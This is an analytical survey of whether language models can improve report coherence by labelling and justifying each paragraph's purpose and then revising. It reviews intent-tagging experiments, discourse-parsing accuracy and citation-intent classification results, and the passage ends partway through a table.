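# Intent-aware self-critique and revision in language models

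## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Intent-aware self-critique is a proposed way for a language model to revise its own writing. The model drafts a text, states each paragraph's purpose, justifies that statement, and rewrites the draft wherever a paragraph does not match its stated purpose. It is not yet known whether this makes the text more coherent, meaning that its parts connect better and build toward its overall aim.

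The proposal comes from one sentence in *Improving Attributed Long-Form Question Answering with Intent Awareness* (Zhao, Naik and colleagues, March 2026), a paper presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The paper studies the long, cited reports that models write in answer to scientific questions. Its discussion section suggests that stated purposes might also be useful in "refinement loops", in which a model criticises its own draft, justifies how it organised the text, and then revises it. Zhao and colleagues did not test this. In their experiments, the model states its purposes before or during writing and never revises the draft. The reports improved, mostly in their citations, but this result comes from a procedure without self-critique or revision. The conference slides do not list refinement loops among the future directions, and no direct test of the whole loop seems to have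 appeared since.

### The terms

An intent is the purpose a passage serves, such as defining a term or comparing two methods. An intent label is a short tag for that purpose, taken from a fixed list. Zhao and colleagues use eight labels for paragraphs: exposition, definition, argumentation, compare-contrast, cause-effect, problem-solution, evaluation and narration. They took the list from earlier research on essays and dropped a category for expressing emotion, which scientific reports rarely need. They use a separate list of six labels for citations.

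The model follows the label with a rationale, a sentence or two explaining why the label fits. A label alone can be hard to check, since almost any paragraph that mentions two things could pass as "compare-contrast". A rationale such as "compares the price of heat from a pump with the price of heat from a boiler" is specific enough that a critic can check it against the paragraph and find it wrong.

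Rhetorical structure is how the parts of a text relate to one another and to its aim. Labeling each paragraph captures only some of this. Labels can identify paragraph three as a definition and paragraph six as an argument without showing that the argument depends on the definition. Linguists have frameworks for describing such links. The best known, Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), represents a text as a tree of units joined by relations such as contrast or cause. Zhao and colleagues concede that their own scheme is flat, while human authors nest their purposes. They suggest that trees or graphs of intents might help models avoid writing a series of well-formed but rather isolated paragraphs.

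A report can be fluent and accurate without being coherent, because every sentence can be grammatical and true while the paragraphs fail to form a connected whole. In *Which course?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe language models roughly this way, as fluent on the surface but often weak at global consistency, logical flow and planning across a whole text. Their paper is about teaching an undergraduate course, so this description is informed opinion rather than a measurement.

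Self-refinement is a loop in which a model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it, with no change to its weights (the numbers set by training). *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is the usual reference and uses a single model for all three steps. The intent-aware proposal keeps that loop and specifies what the criticism should be about.

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares texts. Zhao and colleagues used a different judge for each of their three benchmarks. On one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged reports by several models, including the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the writer, the critic and the judge are all language models, they may well miss the same faults.

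### Planning and reviewing in human writers

The loop has a precedent in research on how people write. Around 1980, Linda Flower and John Hayes rejected the view of writing as a fixed sequence of stages. Becker describes their 1981 model in *A Review of Writing Model Research Based on Cognitive Processes*. In the model, a writer plans, translates ideas into words, and reviews the result, moving among these activities in any order under the control of what Flower and Hayes called a monitor. Reviewing consists of evaluating the text and changing it.

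Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia came even closer to the present proposal in 1983. They thought that most writers, when rereading, see the text they had in mind and miss the one on the page. Their remedy was a routine called "compare, diagnose, operate", in which writers compare their words with their intention, work out what is wrong, and then make the change. The intent-aware loop is almost the same routine, except that a written label and rationale replace the intention in the writer's head.

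Becker describes a study in which schoolchildren followed the routine with the help of cards that offered diagnoses and suggestions. Seventy-four percent thought it made writing easier, but the children's revisions usually did not improve the text, and the children could not explain why they had chosen a particular card. The result may not apply to language models, but it does show that a writer can follow every step of a diagnostic routine without identifying any problem in the text.

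In a 1986 study by Flower and others, participants turned a coach's letter to a colleague into a handout for first-year students. The researchers had planted problems in the letter. Expert writers detected only 58 percent of them, but their finished versions eliminated 91 percent. When experts saw a large problem or many small ones, they tended to rewrite wholesale, which also removed problems they had never identified. Students had more trouble finding the problems and added new ones. A loop that repairs only the faults it has identified could therefore leave some that a plain rewrite would remove, though a plain rewrite by a weak writer may do harm.

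Hayes later removed the monitor, planning and reviewing from the psychological model of writing in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*. This barely weakens the proposal, which borrows a procedure from writing research and does not depend on language models having the same mental processes as people.

### Why finished texts hide their purposes

Zhao and colleagues argue that a language model can process many paragraphs in training without learning what they are for. The purposes are mostly absent from the training text because writers plan what they write but publish only the result.

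The proposal's main evidence comes from *ScholaWrite* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which recorded computer science graduate students writing five papers over four months and labelled some 62,000 edits by intention. Generating ideas, organising them and planning sections made up 9.7 percent of the edits. In one example, a student typed the main point of a paragraph still to be written into the source file as a hidden comment, which readers of the finished paper never see. The percentage is a rough measure of planning because it counts edits rather than hours and leaves out any planning the students did away from the keyboard.

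A training experiment lends some indirect support. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat published text as the compressed product of a longer thought process. They had GPT-4o-mini reconstruct the missing thoughts behind mathematical web pages, then trained a small model on the pages with those thoughts inserted. It solved 25.4 percent of the problems in a mathematics benchmark, compared with 5.7 percent for a model trained on the raw pages and 19.4 percent for one trained on step-by-step paraphrases. The pages evidently left out something useful, but the reconstructed thoughts were mostly background facts and steps of derivations. The experiment therefore does not settle whether the purposes of paragraphs are also worth recovering.

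### The loop as an algorithm

Zhao and colleagues never spell out the steps of a refinement loop. A natural reading of their sentence goes like this:

1. Draft. The model writes the text, working from a plan that gives each paragraph a purpose.
2. Label. The model rereads the draft and gives every paragraph an intent label.
3. Justify. For each label the model writes a rationale that points to something in the paragraph.
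4. Compare. The model checks each label and rationale against the words of the paragraph, then against the plan, and then reads the whole sequence for gaps and bad ordering.
5. Revise. For each mismatch the model rewrites the paragraph, moves it, or corrects the plan.
6. Accept or reject. The model sets the new version beside the old one and keeps it only if it is better.
7. Stop, if a pass finds no mismatch or the loop reaches a set number of rounds. Otherwise return to step 2.

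Existing systems already include parts of this proposal. In *CoWriter* (2026), a system for co-writing with a model, the model must check every new paragraph against a stated writing goal, which corresponds to the proposal's comparison with the plan. The user must then approve the paragraph before drafting continues. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a critic for short texts that explain a prediction. The critic can propose four kinds of edit (change, insert, delete, reorder) or report that it finds no coherence issue, in which case the writing model leaves the text unchanged. This system has the proposal's revising and stopping steps, but not its intent labels.

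Step 4 needs both the text and the plan. If the model labels a paragraph only from the text, it can always pick a label that fits. For example, it could label a paragraph "exposition" when the paragraph should have compared two methods but describes only one, and the fault would be invisible without the plan. If the model instead copies its labels from the plan without rereading, every label agrees with the plan, and a fault can be found only by reading the paragraph itself. The plan can also be wrong, since writers often discover what they want to say while writing. Step 5 therefore allows the model to correct the plan.

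In an invented example of the loop, a user asks whether to replace a gas boiler with a heat pump and supplies some notes: electricity costs 30 pence a kilowatt-hour, gas costs 8 pence, and the boiler turns 90 percent of the gas's energy into heat. The model plans and writes five paragraphs, then labels them.

| Paragraph | What it contains (invented) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How each system heats a house | Exposition |
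| 2 | The pump is efficient, because its coefficient of performance is 3 | Evaluation |
| 3 | "That figure of 3" is heat delivered divided by electricity used | Definition |
| 4 | Opens with a promise to compare running costs, then gives only the pump's: 10 pence per kilowatt-hour of heat | Compare-contrast |
| 5 | Recommends the pump as cheaper to run | Argumentation |

For paragraph 4, the model writes the rationale "compares the cost of heat from the pump with the cost from the boiler". The paragraph never gives a cost for the boiler, so it doesn't match its rationale. The problem with paragraphs 2 and 3 is harder to catch because each fits its own label. They are in the wrong order, since the reader needs the definition before it appears, and the model can find this only by reading the paragraphs in sequence.

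In the first round of revision, the model puts the definition before the evaluation and adds the missing half of the comparison, which is that heat from the boiler costs 8 ÷ 0.9, or about 8.9 pence per kilowatt-hour. Both changes are based on the user's notes and fix the fault, so the model accepts them.

The second round finds two problems created by the first. The definition still opens with "That figure of 3", which no longer refers to anything earlier in the text. The recommendation in paragraph 5 no longer fits paragraph 4, which now shows that the pump costs more to run at these prices. The model fixes the opening of the definition and rewrites the recommendation. A third round finds no mismatch, and the loop stops.

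In this example, the label check exposed a false conclusion because the missing comparison happened to refute it. That won't always be the case. If the notes had left out the price of gas, the model could have looked it up, or relabelled paragraph 4 as exposition and dropped the claim in paragraph 5. But it could also have invented a price. Paragraph 4 would then contain the comparison its label calls for, and a check on labels alone would pass it. Deciding whether to accept a revision therefore requires checking more than whether the labels now fit.

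### Three designs that are easy to confuse

Researchers attach intents to writing in at least three ways, and results from one do not carry over automatically to another.

Some methods specify the intent before the text is written. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the model writes a label and rationale before it writes the paragraph. *IGA* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) had earlier presented a writing assistant based on a related principle, in which the human writer inserts a tag asking for, say, a description or a contrast, and the model fills it in. When the label comes first, it serves as an instruction, so a mismatch between label and text means the text didn't follow it.

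Labeling a finished draft is a different task from writing to order. The label describes the paragraph, and a mismatch between them may only mean that the model misread the paragraph. The intent-aware loop depends on the model's ability to label drafts accurately, and writing well to order does not show that it can. For example, a model might write a good comparison when asked for one but fail to notice that a paragraph it wrote earlier contains no comparison.

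The remaining design labels edits, as Le and colleagues did with their students' keystrokes. Here each label names an edit intention, the purpose of a change, and the labels are easy to misread. In the invented draft, paragraph 3 is a definition, but moving it is a "structural" edit in Le and colleagues' terms. Their "coherence" label, for edits that link sentences or paragraphs or make objects consistent, covers 3.3 percent of the edits they recorded. That figure doesn't measure how coherent the papers were, because the label records what the writer was trying to do and would be the same if the edit had made the paragraph worse.

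## Stating the purpose of each paragraph before writing it

The best evidence about intents in long reports comes from models that state a purpose first and then write to it. Zhao and colleagues used only a prompt to get a model to do this. The model inserts short notes about its purposes while writing the report from top to bottom.

### How the tags work

Every note, or tag, consists of an opening marker, a type in square brackets, a rationale and a closing marker. The tag comes directly before the paragraph it describes. In the invented report on heating, the compare-contrast label and its rationale would come before the fourth paragraph. Since a language model generates each word based on all the earlier text, the tag can influence the whole paragraph.

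The prompt defines the eight paragraph types by their main function, and the definitions overlap. Argumentation supports a claim with evidence, evaluation judges something against criteria, and compare-contrast describes similarities and differences. A paragraph concluding that one method beats another could fit any of the three, but the model must pick one.

Citations have their own six types, taken from an earlier scheme for classifying citations in research papers. A citation can give background on the field, motivate a goal or method, or mark something that the sentence uses. It can also mark an extension of the cited work, a comparison or contrast with it, or an idea for future research. Each citation's rationale has to connect the sentence to the relevant part of the source without repeating the sentence, and no two citations may share a rationale.

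The model writes a paragraph tag before the paragraph, so the tag works as an instruction. It writes a citation tag, which explains why it is citing something, after the claim but before the citation itself. The citation tag therefore justifies a sentence that already exists and can affect only the choice of source and the text that follows.

For each question, Zhao and colleagues searched Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and had a language model trim the results to the useful passages. The model being tested received the same passages whether or not it used tags, so better searching can't explain any improvement.

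The method doesn't include an outline. The model chooses the purpose of each paragraph only after writing the ones before it, and it doesn't have to state in the tag how the new paragraph relates to the others. The prompt separately includes instructions to use themed sections and a logical flow, but these are general instructions that any writing prompt might contain.

### Results on three benchmarks

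Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus (listed as version 4 in the results but 4.1 in the setup). These are 2025 models, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

The first benchmark, SQA-CS-V2, has 100 complex scientific questions in its test set. A judge model checks whether each answer covers a list of key points, whether its paragraphs address the question, whether the cited sources support the claims (citation precision), and whether claims that need support have it (citation recall). The overall score is the average of these four scores.

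DeepScholar Bench has models write the related-work sections of 63 recent papers and scores the sections on coverage of essential facts, organization and citations. ResearchQA contributes 50 questions about artificial intelligence and scores the answers only on key points. The models answered these questions from memory, so they used paragraph tags but no citation tags.

| Score without tags → with tags | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus |
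|---|---|---|---|
| SQA-CS-V2, overall | 85.1 → 86.0 | 88.1 → 89.7 | 85.4 → 89.0 |
| SQA-CS-V2, citation precision | 89.4 → 89.9 | 93.2 → 95.7 | 89.6 → 95.1 |
| SQA-CS-V2, citation recall | 63.4 → 66.9 | 82.4 → 86.1 | 79.6 → 86.0 |
| DeepScholar Bench, overall | 46.8 → 43.2 | 54.8 → 57.8 | 58.1 → 59.9 |
| DeepScholar Bench, citation precision | 39.1 → 27.2 | 53.0 → 61.1 | 56.6 → 60.1 |
| DeepScholar Bench, organization | 61.1 → 64.1 | 63.1 → 58.0 | 64.1 → 65.3 |
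| ResearchQA, key points | 76.3 → 79.3 | 71.9 → 74.0 | 74.3 → 75.7 |

All three models improved on SQA-CS-V2, and citations account for at least four-fifths of each gain. The scores for picking out key facts and staying on topic hardly moved, as the models were already good at both and had little room to improve.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether chance alone could plausibly produce the two smaller gains on this benchmark. The p-value was 0.013 for Gemini and 0.072 for o3. They count both gains as significant because they set the threshold at 0.1, but only Gemini's is significant at the more usual 0.05.

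The exception to the general improvement is o3 on DeepScholar Bench, where citation precision fell by 12 points. o3 already cited sources in an unusual way. Zhao and colleagues read 20 of its claims and found that nearly 60 percent added details about a paper that were missing from the supplied passages and must have come from the model's memory. A citation tag doesn't prevent this, and it may give the model another place to add such details.

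The paper's headline figure for large models is an average gain of 2.9 points, which doesn't follow from the main results. The nine differences in the table (three models on three benchmarks) average about 1.5. The conference slides by Zhao and colleagues leave out o3, but the average without it is still 2.25. A second headline figure, a gain of 3.7 points in citation scores, matches the results on SQA-CS-V2 alone. The same calculation for the overall scores gives 2.0. The 1.5-point average is the safer summary because it includes every result.

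### Were the reports better organised?

A report can have excellent citations and still be disjointed. The measure closest to coherence in these experiments is the organization score on DeepScholar Bench, for which GPT-4o judges the structure and coherence of the text. With tags, o3 gained 3.0 points, Claude gained 1.2 and Gemini lost 5.1. The average barely changed, from 62.8 to 62.5.

Stated purposes may still help organization. The test covers only 63 related-work sections, and Zhao and colleagues report no significance test for this score. They also found the original task too vague, so they gave the models the sub-headings from the published version of each section. These headings and their order settle much of a section's structure, which leaves less for the tags to improve.

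When o3 used paragraph tags without citation tags, its organization score rose to 66.0, almost five points above its score without any tags. Its citation precision returned to 39.1, the same as without tags, and its overall score of 49.3 was higher than in both earlier versions. The citation tags seem to have hurt this model's performance. But Zhao and colleagues ran this version to follow up on o3's poor result, and they don't report it for any other large model. Gemini would have been the most informative one to test, since its organization score had fallen the most.

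Gemini's citation precision on this benchmark rose by eight points while its organization fell by five, which may reflect a trade-off. On SQA-CS-V2, the tags led it to use a larger share of the sources it was given. If it did the same here, it may have crowded its paragraphs, but this is a guess, and Claude improved slightly on both measures.

A simpler possible explanation for the flat average is that the tags don't provide an outline, so paragraphs that each serve their purpose can still be in the wrong order, as in the heating example.

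### Which part of the method matters

Zhao and colleagues ran Gemini with each kind of tag alone to separate their effects. The overall score on SQA-CS-V2 was 88.1 without tags, 88.6 with citation tags, 89.1 with paragraph tags and 89.7 with both. They conclude that the two kinds complement each other.

The component scores complicate this conclusion. Either kind of tag alone raised citation recall by more than three points, and using both raised it no further. The combination did better overall mainly because its paragraphs stayed on topic. The score for staying on topic fell from 94.1 to 91.7 with citation tags alone and to 92.9 with paragraph tags alone, but rose to 94.5 with both.

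Although their instructions concern the function of the text, paragraph tags helped citations nearly as much as citation tags did. Writing down a paragraph's purpose may help the model choose evidence for it, or the benefit may come from writing any extra text before the paragraph. A control in which the model wrote equally long notes on another subject could separate these explanations, but the experiments don't include one.

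It is also unclear which questions the comparison uses. Zhao and colleagues say they ran their ablations (tests that remove one part of a method at a time) on a separate validation set of 100 questions, and they caption this table as development data. Yet the rows for no tags and for both tags match the test-set results in every column. Either the caption is wrong, or the table compares scores on different questions. If the questions differ, we can learn very little from a half-point gap between versions.

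The same table includes two familiar prompting methods. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before answering, scored 81.3, and ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions such as searches, scored 77.6. Both scored well below the tags, but also below the ordinary prompt without tags, which scored 88.1. They are weak baselines because they worsened both the reports' citations and their coverage of key points. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it answers by default, which leaves less for a step-by-step instruction to add.

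The particular list of types does not seem to matter much. Gemini scored 89.7 with the fixed list and 89.3 when it generated its own types. It scored 91.6 when the prompt supplied only the three most common types of each kind and allowed it to add others. As with the earlier figures, it is unclear which questions these scores cover. A fixed list would still make it easier for a refinement loop to compare a label with a plan, because without one the model used "example", "exemplify" and "instance" for the same purpose.

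Zhao and colleagues also had the model plan its citations before writing. It gave each source a relevance score and a likely purpose, then worked from the reordered sources. This raised Claude's overall score from 85.4 to 89.4, a slightly larger gain than the tags inside the text had produced. Gemini's score rose only from 88.1 to 88.4. They did not try having the model decide the purpose of every paragraph before writing any of them, which would have been the more interesting experiment for coherence.

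### Stating an intent before every sentence

*SWI* (Yin, Hwang and Carenini, 2025) tests whether it helps for a model to state its intent before every sentence, a smaller unit than the paragraph. The method is called Speaking with Intent. The prompt doesn't list intent types, so the model describes each intent in its own words. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model.

In one example, a model summarises a news story about a dog that balances a tennis ball. The model first writes that it will describe the trick, then describes it. Next, it writes that it will mention the dog's other interests, then mentions swimming. After several such steps, it writes a final summary, which is treated as its answer.

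On mathematics problems, the average score rose from 51.74 to 55.08 percent. Yin and colleagues also tried Plan-and-Solve, a prompt that asks the model to devise its whole plan before carrying it out. With that prompt the model scored 49.45 percent, lower than with no plan. Stating intents along the way may suit a small model working through a calculation, since it can adjust to what it has just found. A report is different because its opening has to prepare the reader for the end.

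The method was only slightly ahead of chain-of-thought prompting, at 52.98, and slightly behind a one-sentence prompt, at 55.50. The prompt tells the model to analyse the intent of the question, find relevant information and reason step by step, but doesn't require it to state its own purposes. So the mathematics results support thinking about purpose in some form, but they don't show that stating it sentence by sentence is what helps.

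The largest gain came on multiple-choice questions, where average accuracy rose from 51.57 to 61.65 percent. I would not put much weight on the size of that gain.

Without intents, the model scored 20.74 percent on one set of four-option questions and 29.58 percent on a set of three-option questions, both worse than random guessing. Something other than reasoning ability must have lowered these baseline scores, perhaps the way the scoring method extracted the model's answers.

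Summarisation is the task closest to report writing. Across six collections of articles and dialogues, a standard measure of word overlap with human summaries rose from 17.11 to 19.03. Yin and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini break 100 summaries from each collection into facts and compare them with the facts in the human summaries. On news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail, the summaries became more selective. The share of the model's facts that also appeared in the human summary rose from 26 to 34 percent, but the share of the human summary's facts that the model included fell from 76 to 56 percent. A score combining both measures rose by 1.4 points.

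The example of the dog suggests that the improvement could also come from writing twice. By the time the model writes its final summary, it has already told the story once, sentence by sentence, so the final version is in effect a rewrite of a first draft. Testing a version of the method that drafts and rewrites without stating intents would help settle the question.

Human evaluators rated the intents from 1 to 3 on criteria that included "coherence", which here means how well the analysis fits the intents stated before it, not how well the parts of a text connect. The average coherence scores on the two summarisation collections were 2.83 and 2.70, so even a small model's analysis mostly matched its stated intents.

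Yin and colleagues make a more modest claim in the abstract of the version they published in October 2025 at INLG, a conference on language generation. They claim an improvement over writing without explicit intents and no longer mention chain-of-thought prompting.

### Giving the model the structure of its sources

Neither of these methods describes how one passage relates to another. *Disco-RAG* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) does, but for the sources and not for the text the model is about to write. It builds on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question.

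In one example, a passage about vitamin D reports a 12 percent lower incidence of flu, and another reports no significant overall effect. A model that treats the passages as a list may conclude that vitamin D prevents flu. If it recognises that the first finding holds only under certain conditions, it can answer that the vitamin may help people who are deficient.

To make such relations explicit, a language model first turns each passage into an RST tree, which also separates core statements from supporting ones. It then looks at all the retrieved passages together and labels the relation between each pair, or marks the pair as unrelated. It uses the trees and this graph of relations to plan the answer, then writes the answer from the passages, trees, graph and plan.

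Liu and colleagues tested the system on Loong, a benchmark of questions about long collections of documents, with GPT-4 Turbo scoring the answers out of 100. With Llama-3.3-70B, the average score rose from 49.33 with standard RAG to 62.07 with the system. On the longest collections, it rose from 35.61 to 54.62. Results also improved on a set of ambiguous questions and in summaries of scientific papers for general readers.

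Planning by itself contributed little. When Liu and colleagues added an ordinary free-form plan to standard RAG, the score rose to only 50.64, or 51.38 when the plan came before the search. Removing the plan from the full system lowered the score by 2.3 points, compared with 5.9 for the trees and 5.0 for the graph. Most of the benefit therefore came from analysing the sources. A lighter analysis that only labelled the links between passages with words such as "however" and "therefore" was not enough, scoring 50.41.

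They also deliberately damaged parts of the structure. The table compares some of the resulting scores with the scores after removing the same component completely.

| Component | Intact system | Part of the component scrambled | Component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 62.07 | 55.48 (relation labels shuffled) | 56.22 |
| Graph | 62.07 | 55.50 (relation labels replaced) | 57.10 |
| Plan | 62.07 | 57.50 (steps shuffled) | 59.75 |

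Liu and colleagues emphasise that every damaged version still beat standard RAG. But in each row, the version with errors in a component did worse than the version without that component. The differences are small, between 0.7 and 2.3 points, and come from single runs. Still, they are all in the same direction and suggest that wrong labels can mislead a model.

The intact system's labels were also imperfect, but its structure was evidently good enough to help. On a standard test of RST parsing, the model scored 58.6 for identifying relations, close to the 60.0 of a parser trained for the task. In a small sample, human annotators found 72 percent of the model's trees, 80 percent of its graphs and 93 percent of its plans broadly acceptable.

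It is harder to say whether the answers were more coherent, because neither evaluation rated coherence separately. GPT-4 Turbo's score covers comprehensiveness, clarity and following instructions. Three graduate students rated summaries of 15 articles for relevance, simplicity, conciseness and faithfulness, and preferred the new system to standard RAG on all four.

### From planning to revision

If a model states a paragraph's purpose after writing it, that statement only describes the text and can be wrong. So even if stating purposes beforehand helps a model write, stating them afterwards may not help it revise.

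After correctly labelling a finished paragraph, a model still has to notice when the label conflicts with the plan, work out which of the two is wrong, and write something better. A single-pass experiment tests none of these abilities. The results with scrambled structure also suggest that labelling mistakes could do harm, because a model may "repair" a sound paragraph to match a bad label.

Good planning may also leave fewer faults for revision to fix. If a model usually writes what it has announced, as the evaluators of Speaking with Intent found, then checking each paragraph against its announced purpose will turn up few faults. The remaining faults are likely to lie between paragraphs. A fair test of the revision loop would therefore start from a report written with tags. For Gemini on SQA-CS-V2, the loop would have to score above 89.7, not just above 88.1, to show that it adds anything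 to planning.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the improvement was mostly in citations, while organization did not change on average. Even if the whole benefit carried over to revision, it would mainly improve citations, and we would still lack evidence that it improves coherence.

The proposal does have an advantage that these experiments could not measure. A model that tags its third paragraph before writing the sixth can't account for a term that the sixth will use and the third should have defined, whereas a model rereading a finished draft has both paragraphs in its context. Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can label finished text accurately enough for the labels to be useful, although the text was other people's and the labels were used to write something new. A model labelling its own draft might do as well, or it might label each paragraph with the purpose it was meant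 to serve, whether or not the paragraph serves it.

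## Labelling and justifying the structure of a finished draft

Labelling a finished draft is a reading task, and how well a model does it depends on how much structure it has to recover. Without special training, models are poor at identifying the full tree of relations between the parts of a text. Naming the purpose of a single paragraph is easier, but few recent studies have measured how often models get it right.

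### Recovering the full structure

The units in an RST tree are roughly clauses. An invented sentence about heating has three:

1. The pump is efficient,
2. but it costs more to run
3. because electricity is expensive.

Unit 3 explains unit 2, so they join first, under the relation "cause". The pair then joins unit 1 under "concession", since the writer grants that the pump is efficient before making the main point. Each join also has a more central side, called the nucleus, which is unit 2 in the first join and the pair in the second. Keeping only the nuclei leaves "it costs more to run", which is the main point of the sentence.

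A parser is a program that draws such trees. The strictest common score, called Full, credits a join only if it covers the right units, marks the right nucleus and names the right relation. Suppose a parser joined units 1 and 2 first, as a concession, and then attached unit 3 as a cause. It would score zero despite having found both relations, because its concession covers the wrong units and the join that covers the whole sentence has the wrong relation. An early mistake in a tree tends to make the joins above it wrong too.

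*Worth Their Weights?* (Gessler and Zeldes, 2026) compared trained parsers with large models given only a prompt. The prompt contained the list of relations and five articles with their correct trees. The test set was 38 Wall Street Journal articles from RST-DT, the standard corpus for this task. In the end-to-end version, the parser must divide the raw text into units before building the tree.

| System | Preparation | Articles with a valid tree | Full score |
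|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) | Prompt with five examples | 29 of 38 | 28.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 (397 billion) | Same, with output forced into a valid format | 38 of 38 | 24.0 |
| Small text encoder (150 million) | Trained on the corpus | 38 of 38 | 48.6 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | Fine-tuned on the corpus | 38 of 38 | 55.1 |

Formatting errors explain part of DeepSeek's low score. Its output was malformed for nine articles, and each of these counted as zero. If the nine were of average length, its score on the other 29 would be roughly 33 to 37, still far below the trained parsers. Formatting also affected Qwen's score. Given the correct units, Qwen scored 28.1 when a grammar forced its output into the right format and 12.4 without the grammar. Formatting errors can therefore more than halve a model's score, but correct formatting doesn't make it a good parser, and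 a trained model about ten thousand times smaller than DeepSeek did much better.

Gessler and Zeldes used open models so that others could repeat the work. They did not test the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic, which may do better. News articles are also a fairly narrow test. On GUM, a corpus that covers sixteen genres of writing and speech and uses a finer set of relations, DeepSeek scored 19.4 and the best of the trained parsers scored 46.5.

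In *How much progress have we made on RST discourse parsing?*, Morey, Muller and Asher (2017) measured agreement between human annotators on 53 RST-DT articles that had two sets of annotations, and got 55.0 on the same measure. The fine-tuned Gemma, with a score of 55, therefore agrees with the corpus about as well as a second person did, although only five of those 53 articles are in the test set. DeepSeek's 28.2 is best judged against the human score, which is about twice as high, rather than against a perfect 100.

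Scores from different papers can be hard to compare because scoring conventions differ. Morey and colleagues rescored the same parser output under two conventions and got 57.6 with one that many papers had used and 46.3 with a stricter one. Such differences may help explain why the model that Liu and colleagues prompted scored almost twice as high at identifying relations as DeepSeek, which scored 30.3.

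For a loop meant to improve coherence, a parser's accuracy on long spans matters more than its average score. Given the correct units, all the trained parsers found 91 to 94 percent of the spans that contain two units. For spans of 9 to 16 units, about the length of a paragraph, the stronger parsers found 50 to 59 percent and the weaker ones 33 to 42 percent. On GUM, when the nucleus and relation also had to be right, no parser recovered more than 19 percent of spans of 17 to 32 units. Parsers are therefore least reliable on the links between whole paragraphs, which are the most important to get right in a report.

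Parsers also did better when a word such as "but" or "although" marked the relation. This is a problem for self-critique, because a weak draft may omit the connecting word or use "however" where there is no contrast.

Some of the errors may be disagreements about conventions rather than failures to understand the text. In *RAG-RST*, Sediqin and Argamon (2026) point out that the same two clauses can count as "elaboration" or "background" depending on the writer's purpose, and that annotation rules set the boundary between them. They gave LLaMA-3 one pair of units at a time, without asking it to build a tree. It scored 0.738 out of 1 for the relation and 0.794 for the nucleus. When they added up to 50 similar pairs with correct labels, the scores rose to 0.788 and 0.846. They chose the number of examples using the same articles that produced these scores, which may slightly overstate the improvement.

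A refinement loop needs the model to use labels the same way across planning, labelling and checking, but the labels don't have to follow the conventions of a linguistic corpus. Low agreement with RST-DT is therefore weaker evidence against the loop than it seems, though a model that can't identify which passages belong together will have trouble under any convention.

### One label for each paragraph

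The intent-aware loop uses a much simpler structure than a tree. Three units can form only two different trees, but ten can form 4,862, even before choosing a relation and a nucleus for each of the nine joins. The loop instead assigns each paragraph one of eight labels. The draft already has its paragraph breaks, and a wrong label on one paragraph doesn't change the others.

This makes the task easier, but there seem to be no recent published figures for models' accuracy on the eight paragraph types or similar lists. The closest evidence comes from related tasks and is mixed.

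*On the Influence of Discourse Relations in Persuasive Texts* (2025) evaluates 40 combinations of a language model and a prompt on 126 short passages from an annotation manual, which ought to be clear cases. Each combination had to choose the discourse relation in a passage from a list with definitions and examples. None was good enough to label a dataset without human help.

Models seem to be particularly weak at interpreting contrast. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) covers models up to GPT-5.2 and a task in which the model decides how an argument bears on a claim. The most common error was misreading a contrast, such as when a writer concedes one point to make another. Models also tended to interpret a statement on its own and lose track of what its pronouns referred to. When labelling a report, such a model might mistake a paragraph's concession for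 its main point and mislabel the paragraph.

People disagree about fine distinctions too. In *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026), two annotators rated how much pairs of main arguments from opinion essays overlapped. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.61 on a four-step scale and 0.80 on a two-step scale. A language model matched the two annotators on 69 and 63 percent of the four-step labels, and on 93 percent of the two-step labels. The eight paragraph types overlap, so they may also be hard to label consistently. Checking only whether a paragraph compares two things will probably be more reliable than choosing between "evaluation", "argumentation" and "compare-contrast".

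Better figures are available for citations, using the same six purposes as Zhao and colleagues. In *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?*, Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested how well twelve small and medium-sized open models could choose a citation's purpose from the citing text. They used ACL-ARC, a set of about 2,000 citations with human labels, and measured performance by F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. The best model, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 50 out of 100 with no examples and 60 to 65 in its best settings with examples. Fine-tuning on human labels raised the score to 68.5.

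The number of categories makes a large difference. On SciCite, another dataset, which has only three categories (background, method and comparison of results), the same model scored 75 without examples and up to 86.8 after fine-tuning. These models date from 2024. Today's are much stronger, but there seem to be no comparable scores for the leading models on the six-way task.

The newer *MUSES* (2026) gives an idea of how consistently people can label citations. Two annotators separately labelled 300 citations with a different list of six roles and reached a kappa of 0.715, which is good but leaves room for honest disagreement. A classifier built on an 8-billion-parameter model then decided only whether each citation was "generative", the paper's term for three of the six roles. It found 93 percent of the generative citations, but 37 percent of those it flagged were not generative, so a critic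 with that error rate would raise many false alarms.

A model labelling its own citations has some advantages over these classifiers. It has the whole report in its context, along with the passage it is citing and perhaps a note of why it chose that source. But the note can mislead it, because it records what the model meant the citation to do, which may differ from what the citation does in the finished draft.

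### How models label their own reports

Zhao and colleagues counted the labels that three models gave to the citations in their reports and compared them with the human labels in ACL-ARC.

| Purpose of citation (% of labels) | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus | Human-labelled papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 28.2 | 29.6 | 21.1 | 51.9 |
| Uses | 40.4 | 55.9 | 47.4 | 18.5 |
| Comparison or contrast | 4.7 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 17.5 |
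| Motivation | 10.6 | 7.1 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| Extension | 6.9 | 0.7 | 12.8 | 3.7 |
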